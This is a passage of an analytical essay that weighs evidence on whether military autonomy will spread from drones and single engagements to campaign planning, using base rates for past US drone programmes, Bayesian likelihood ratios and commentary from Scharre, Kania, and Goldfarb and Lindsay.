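Several of these codes are debatable. Counting the X-47B and Gremlins as failures is harsh, because neither was meant to enter service directly. Skyborg also counts as a failure, although CCA took over its work. The MQ-25 gets a "no" for autonomy because the Navy's secretary had promised an autonomous strike aircraft, even though the tanker will do much of its own flying. The Predator entered service as a surveillance drone and got missiles later, so its combat role was not planned from the start. The Predator and Reaper have no autonomy code because their makers designed them for remote pilots.

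With no successes in seven, the plain success rate is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that success is impossible. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated rate = (successes + 1) / (programmes + 2)

For the seven programmes this gives 1/9, or 11 per cent, on all three outcomes. Other choices of cases give different results.

| Programmes included | Fielded at all | Fielded in the combat role planned |
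|---|---|---|
| All seven, with "not yet" counted as failure | 0 of 7: 11% | 0 of 7: 11% |
| Only those with a settled outcome | 0 of 4: 17% | 0 of 5: 14% |
| All seven, if the MQ-25 enters service | 1 of 7: 22% | 0 of 7: 11% |
| All seven, plus Predator and Reaper | 2 of 9: 27% | 1 of 9: 18% |

Including the two successes more than doubles the estimate for fielding. Both are armed American drones that commanders used heavily in war, so leaving them out makes the record look worse than it was. But people fly them by remote control, mostly where the enemy has few air defences, so they are poor evidence about autonomous jets meant to fight China.

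### How far to trust the base rate

Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely initially, seven failures would leave a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below about 31 per cent. That rules out optimism about a typical programme, but it is compatible with one success in four.

Even counting seven cases overstates the evidence, because some of the programmes are related. The X-47B came out of J-UCAS, and UCLASS came out of the X-47B, so one shift in Navy thinking could have caused several of the failures in the table. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2022) says that experiments with the Valkyrie and two other drones shaped both Skyborg and CCA. If the three Navy-related programmes count as one case and Skyborg and the Valkyrie as another, there are only four cases. The formula then gives 17 per cent,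 and the 95 per cent limit rises to 45 per cent.

The selection is also biased towards programmes that people remember because they were ambitious and disappointing, such as J-UCAS and UCLASS. Drones that entered service without much argument, such as the Army's Gray Eagle, an armed relative of the Predator, attract fewer case studies. Adding the Gray Eagle to the Predator and Reaper would bring the number fielded to three in ten.

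The technology has improved enormously since 2006, but this helps CCA less than one might expect, because technical failure doesn't seem to have ended J-UCAS or UCLASS. Two X-45As could already work together against a target that appeared without warning. Both programs lacked a service that wanted the aircraft enough to pay for it year after year. Better software could help indirectly by making cheaper aircraft more useful, and the war in Ukraine has made commanders far keener on drones, but neither guarantees that a service will keep paying for CCA when its fighters run over budget.

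Both CCA aircraft have also had production contracts since June 2026, a stage that J-UCAS, UCLASS as a strike aircraft, Skyborg and Gremlins never reached. The 11 per cent figure is therefore closer to the chance a programme has at the start, and is too pessimistic for one already in production.

Of the nine aircraft and programmes in the coding table, only the Predator, the Reaper and the MQ-25 have had production contracts from a US service. Two of those three are fielded, which gives an estimated 60 per cent chance that an aircraft with a production contract will be fielded. Only the Reaper is fielded in its planned combat role, and the estimate for that outcome is 40 per cent. Three cases are far too few to take either figure seriously, but the gap between them matches what happened to UCLASS. The Navy gave up on the strike drone it first planned and will probably get an uncrewed carrier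 aircraft about 13 years later.

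## Whether missed delivery targets count against upward creep

Replicator's missed delivery target is weak evidence against upward creep, the forecast that autonomy accepted in single engagements will spread to campaigns and then to national decisions about war. Late budgets and slow factories would have delayed the drones whether or not the forecast is right. Problems with the coordinating software are stronger evidence, but they mostly suggest that creep would take longer.

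### Who expects creep and who doubts it

Few writers predict that autonomy will spread all the way from individual weapons to planning campaigns, and Altmann and Sauer don't. They argue that as weapons get faster, people will keep "at best, general oversight" and the decisions that can wait a few seconds or minutes. They compare this to commercial software. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. One seller eventually stepped in before anyone had bought the book. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when algorithms run away like this, but no authority can suspend a war. This is a good reason to worry about weapons that react to each other.

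Some Chinese officers have considered using AI at higher levels of command. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) reports that a department of China's Central Military Commission had called for using AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command and planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, had deeply impressed Chinese strategists, who likened the player to a general. Some of them predicted the battlefield "singularity", but even they expected people to keep planning and commanding, with ultimate authority over the fighting but without taking part in every decision.

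Kania found no agreed Chinese theory of AI in war, and her evidence is nine years old. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* also reports that Chinese military researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development after uncrewed systems, though a distant one.

Kania also suggests a route to upward creep that has little to do with drones. Chinese commanders tend to distrust their subordinates and keep decisions at the top, and some already use information technology to bypass the levels below them and direct small units. AI might appeal to them as a way around weak staff. Generals would then bring software into the command post to tighten their own control, whether or not it had first succeeded in cheap drones.

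Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, comes closest to describing the whole process. In his interview with Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he said that machines already fight at their own speed in one narrow area, defence against incoming missiles. He expects that area to grow over several decades, perhaps until it covers an entire front. Commanders would then be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change general instructions but not intervene in play. He doesn't think this is inevitable, because armed forces can choose how they use the technology, and he wants people to stay in control.

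*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) makes the best-developed case for doubt. It divides a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgment, which determines how much each outcome matters. AI makes prediction easier, which increases the demand for judgment, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

Suppose a general has 40 spare interceptor missiles. They would be expected to save eight aircraft at an air base or 50 civilians in an allied city. Software could predict both numbers perfectly and still be unable to determine where to place the missiles unless someone had specified how to weigh aircraft against lives and the alliance.

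Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by how much data there is and how hard the judgment is:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Software does well: logistics and administration | Software is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and software work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) adds that commercial AI depends on stable institutions, which may be missing in war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) similarly predicts that in national strategy, AI will improve planning and short-term political forecasts but will not supply judgment or prevent surprise attacks, because the necessary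 data is often missing or deliberately false.

In their own table, the doubters assign software a share of campaign planning and most of logistics. This concedes more than it might seem, because fuel and ammunition determine which attacks are possible. A program that distributed them across a theatre of war would already influence a campaign.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also argue mainly about what software does well, whereas speed alone may push militaries to delegate decisions to machines. Scharre quotes Robert Work's question about how America would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Goldfarb and Lindsay answer that a clever enemy would change the problem to exploit the machines' weaknesses, which would prolong the war.

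Who is right probably depends on the level of command. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds, a mediocre decision now is better than an excellent one in a minute. But having a bad plan ready an hour early helps little in a campaign that lasts for months. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for single engagements and weaker at higher levels of command, unless the fighting becomes so fast that campaigns end in days.

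### The case that the shortfall counts

If the Pentagon couldn't get simple tactical autonomy working in two years, even with senior officials' support, harder kinds are presumably further off. Replicator's drone boats had trouble responding to commands and keeping clear of each other. Software that ran a campaign would have to direct many groups of drones and account for supplies, intelligence and allies.

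This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the work gets harder for software at each higher level of command. A drone boat has to handle waves, weak radio links and engine faults, and a boat whose software is right 95 per cent of the time will still have collisions. A planning program runs in a headquarters with reliable power, and a staff officer can reject its bad suggestions, so it can be useful long before anyone would trust it unsupervised.

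Planning software has its own problems, however. Military Strategy Magazine describes experiments at the US Army War College in which language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember things over long periods. Planning software with those faults might send fuel across a bridge that the enemy had already destroyed. Language models have improved quickly, and developers can connect them to maps, calculators and databases, so the experiments are weak evidence of what such software will be able to do in five years.

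Data may be a harder obstacle to overcome, because even a better model can't plan with information it hasn't received. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that much of the information that decision-support software needs exists only in individual units, often in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets.

The other part of the case is institutional resistance. The services resented paying for Replicator, and an industry source told The Washington Times that some services still disliked DIU, which coordinated it. Organisations that guard their budgets this closely might guard their authority to command even more closely.

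Resistance to upward creep is likely to be strongest where nuclear weapons are involved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that armed forces want weapons that work and that they fully control, above all weapons of mass destruction. It also argues that countries confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack are likely to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Autonomy might therefore spread up to the running of campaigns but not to decisions about nuclear weapons.

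Replicator is poor evidence of this kind of resistance, though, because the services objected mainly to the cost and to an outside office's influence over what they bought. An admiral who doesn't want to give up money for another office's drones might still welcome software that does much of the staff's paperwork.

### The case that it does not

Most of the known causes of the shortfall were unrelated to whether commanders trust software. Factories were slow, budgets were late, and some of the chosen systems cost too much or weren't finished. The exception was the coordinating software. Responsible Statecraft, summarising The Wall Street Journal's investigation, also mentions trouble fitting Replicator's systems into existing command structures.

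Delivering every drone on time wouldn't have given software a larger role in running campaigns, and software for planning and targeting can spread without new aircraft. Kathleen Hicks and Sherman recall that in 2021, two years before Hicks launched Replicator, she sent small teams of experts to the regional commands' headquarters to work on the commands' most urgent uses of data and AI. She put AI into headquarters before she ordered the drones, which reverses the usual forecast that autonomy starts in weapons and moves up to command.

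The spread since then has been fast. The Maven Smart System is software that the American military uses to combine data from many sources and help find targets. It had more than 100,000 users in September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on another tool and on concerns about who will govern such software.

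Other projects aim directly at the operational level. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that DIU expected the first versions of Thunderforge, its planning software, to support "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment". beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, describes several AI agents that criticise a war plan from different angles and point out weaknesses that human planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of Thunderforge in a tabletop exercise in June 2025.

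Militaries have a clear motive for this work even if no drones arrive. In Sempere's *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre said that a force that understands the battlefield and acts faster can leave its enemy "constantly trying to respond to what happened six hours ago". An army could gain that advantage with the tanks and aircraft it already has.

But user counts have the same weakness as drone counts, because 100,000 people can open a program to look at a map without delegating anything to it. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) places tools that gather data and detect patterns at the least autonomous end of its range of systems, and much of Maven's work seems to belong there. Thunderforge was at an early stage in 2025. The Army's COA-GPT, which helps staff plan operations, was still experimental in July 2026 (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape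 Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026).

Command software can also fail for ordinary reasons. A 2025 Army memo quoted by Responsible Statecraft rated a new communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies "very high risk", partly because the Army could not control who saw what.

Even so, software can gain influence without formal authority by filtering what commanders see. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, makes the same point. If Maven shows a commander five targets out of 400, it has made a large part of the choice. Counting deliveries or users would not measure that influence.

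### How scale creates pressure above the single machine

Large numbers of drones could increase autonomy even if each drone were simple. Scharre points out that armies have squads, platoons and companies largely because one person can't direct 10,000 others. He compares the problem to a football match with 100 players a side and 50 balls, which would need a completely different kind of organisation.

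If each commander can direct five subordinates, reaching 10,000 drones takes six levels of command, since five levels reach only 3,125 and six reach 15,625. If each level needs two minutes to understand an order and issue its own, a change of plan takes 12 minutes to reach the drones. Software could send the change to all the drones at once, but this would bypass the officers who adapt orders to local conditions. Software would then have to do that work too, including the work of some officers well above the level of a single engagement.

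Goldfarb and Lindsay agree that larger and faster operations need more coordination, but they expect people to supply much of it. Better sensors and communications led armed forces to build larger headquarters with better-educated staff, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to continue that trend. The two sides disagree about whether armies will handle the extra coordination by hiring officers or buying software.

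The shortfall is some evidence against upward creep, because scale creates pressure for more autonomy only when large numbers of machines work together. The Pentagon has since ordered tens of thousands of small drones, but a soldier can fly those one at a time, so they create much less of this pressure than a few thousand cooperating drones would have.

### What Bayes' rule says about the evidence

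Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A 50 per cent belief in creep means odds of 1. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if creep is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a shortfall like Replicator's had a probability of 0.7 if creep were coming and 0.8 if it weren't. Both numbers are high because Pentagon programmes are often late. The calculation goes as follows:

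1. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875.
2. The new odds are 1 × 0.875 = 0.875.
3. As a probability, that is 0.875 ÷ 1.875, or about 47 per cent.

The shortfall lowers a 50 per cent belief in upward creep by about three points. Evidence twice as likely without creep as with it would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lower the same belief to 33 per cent.

A larger shortfall wouldn't necessarily change this. Suppose the 0.7 consists of a 0.56 chance of a moderate shortfall and a 0.14 chance of a severe one, and the 0.8 consists of 0.64 and 0.16. The ratio is then 0.875 for both moderate and severe shortfalls. Learning that Replicator had delivered 200 drones rather than 900 would be a good reason to think worse of the programme, but not to doubt creep any further. A severe shortfall counts more against creep only if it is especially likely without creep, for example because commanders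 had refused the drones.

The kind of evidence therefore matters more than the size of the miss. Suppose several headquarters received working planning software, used it for two years and then went back to doing the job by hand. That might have a probability of 0.2 if creep were coming and 0.4 if it weren't. It would be much less dramatic than a billion-dollar programme missing its deadline, but it would lower the belief in creep five times as far.

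### Weighing each finding

The table applies the rule to the main findings about the two programmes and what followed them. The ratios are rough judgements, and the last column shows the effect of each finding taken alone.

| Finding | Direction | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator delivered late | Slightly against | 0.875 | 47% |
| CCA production contracts came early | Very slightly for | 1.05 | 51% |
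| People still authorise weapons | Very slightly against | 0.96 | 49% |
| The Pentagon is buying simple drones in bulk | Neither way | 1 | 50% |
| Hegseth is setting up a new command | Slightly for | 1.1 | 52% |
| Headquarters software is in wide use | Modestly for | 1.2 | 55% |

The early CCA contracts show that an American service will pay for uncrewed jets in quantity, a stage several earlier programmes never reached. That removes one obstacle to upward creep. But the Air Force wants the aircraft because they put extra missiles in the air, and it would have the same reason to buy them if generals kept planning every campaign without automation.

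Human authorisation is only weak evidence against creep, because armed forces would very probably insist on it in 2026 either way. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance of seeing an American CCA or Replicator drone with permission to choose its own targets by now if creep were coming, and a 1 per cent chance if it weren't. Seeing that permission would have multiplied the odds of creep by five and raised a 50 per cent belief to 83 per cent. Not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or 0.96, which lowers a 50 per cent belief only to 49 per cent. Each further year without such permission would be more informative than the last if the technology had become ready in the meantime.

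The bulk purchases are evidence both for and against upward creep. They show that an army can buy drones by the tens of thousands and still have a soldier choose every target. But they also create a shortage of pilots and a need to keep attacking through jamming, both of which encourage automation. The ratio is 1 because it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The planned U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command bears on the argument that military institutions resist autonomy. The November memo that Vincent obtained also set a 4 December deadline for instructions to the services on careers in robotics. Officers whose promotion depends on autonomous machines will have reasons to find more uses for them, much as pilots have reasons to defend crewed aircraft. However, the command's stated mission doesn't mention handing over any decision to machines, and Congress hasn't yet passed the law the command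 needs.

The finding about headquarters software gets the highest ratio because it is the only one about the level of command where creep would have to happen. The ratio is still modest because an army that never meant to delegate anything would also want better maps and faster reports.

Multiplying the first five ratios gives 0.97, which takes a 50 per cent belief to 49. Including the sixth gives 1.16 and 54 per cent. These totals are less precise than they look, because multiplication assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether creep is coming, but the bulk purchases and the new command both come from the same defence secretary's enthusiasm for drones. Someone who gave headquarters software a ratio of 2 would reach 66 per cent without disputing anything about Replicator. Most disagreement is likely to be about that software, which the delivery figures don't cover.

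### Later than promised, or never

A delay is much better evidence about when something will happen than about whether it will. The same example shows this if "creep is coming" is split into sooner and later. Suppose creep has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the operational level before 2035, a 25 per cent chance of reaching it later, and a 50 per cent chance of never reaching it. The probability of a shortfall is 60 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the other two.

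| Creep to the operational level | Before the shortfall | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 25% | 20% |
| After 2035 | 25% | 27% |
| Never | 50% | 53% |

The total probability of creep falls to 47 per cent, as before, but the fall is entirely in early creep, and late creep becomes slightly more likely. This fits Scharre's forecast quite well, because he expects the change to take several decades. A two-year programme that misses its deadline hardly tests that forecast.

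New military technology often goes through a period of excessive doubt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes three stages: people first expect too much of a technology, then trust it too little while it keeps improving, and eventually learn what it can do. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loaders and repeaters were mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. About a decade ago, a survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when their capabilities were identical. Replicator's failures could produce similar distrust, which would slow adoption for some years without ending it.

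If forecasters treat every missed date as a mere delay, no evidence could count against upward creep. They should therefore say what they expect and by when. For instance, they might predict that by 2035 at least one major military will routinely let software assign combat forces across a theatre unless an officer objects. If that hasn't happened by then, even though planning software works well and armies have plenty of drones, they should be considerably less confident in upward creep.

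### Signs that would count as creep

The clearest sign of upward creep would be software allocating forces across a theatre. A program that proposes how to divide aircraft and missiles among three regions is a planning aid, but it has gained authority at the operational level if its allocation takes effect unless somebody stops it. Thunderforge is an obvious program to check, since DIU listed theatre-wide allocation among its purposes. Automated supply would be a weaker sign, because Goldfarb and Lindsay expect software to take over logistics even if people keep control of strategy and command.

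Standing permission to engage targets without a person involved, such as approval for CCAs to routinely attack any hostile aircraft in an area, would be a major change at the tactical level. It would strengthen the evidence for the forecast's first step, but it would not show that software had moved above the tactical level. The Pentagon must report to Congress on approvals of lethal autonomous weapons, though the public may see only part of those reports.

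A fall in the number of human approvals per strike would be easier to miss. If officers approved 200 strikes in batches of 20 instead of one by one, approvals would fall from one per strike to 0.05, but officials could still say that a person authorised every attack. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised similar concerns at a Washington hearing in September. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes an "authority gap" between the power a commander holds and the power a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Investigators could measure both problems if weapons recorded each approval and how long the officer took over it.

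How often commanders reject software's advice is also worth watching. Suppose a staff changes 30 of every 100 recommendations in the first year and two in the second. The software may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. Experiments give some reason to suspect that the staff stopped checking. People working with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events it didn't point out, and followed its bad advice even when other, accurate instruments contradicted it. Evaluators could distinguish the two explanations by planting a few bad recommendations in an exercise and counting how many the staff caught.

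It would count against creep, for example, if commanders fought a fast, intense war with good planning software available and still made the allocations themselves because the software's plans kept failing once the enemy adapted. Goldfarb and Lindsay predict something close to this, and it would be much stronger evidence for their view than a late shipment of drones.
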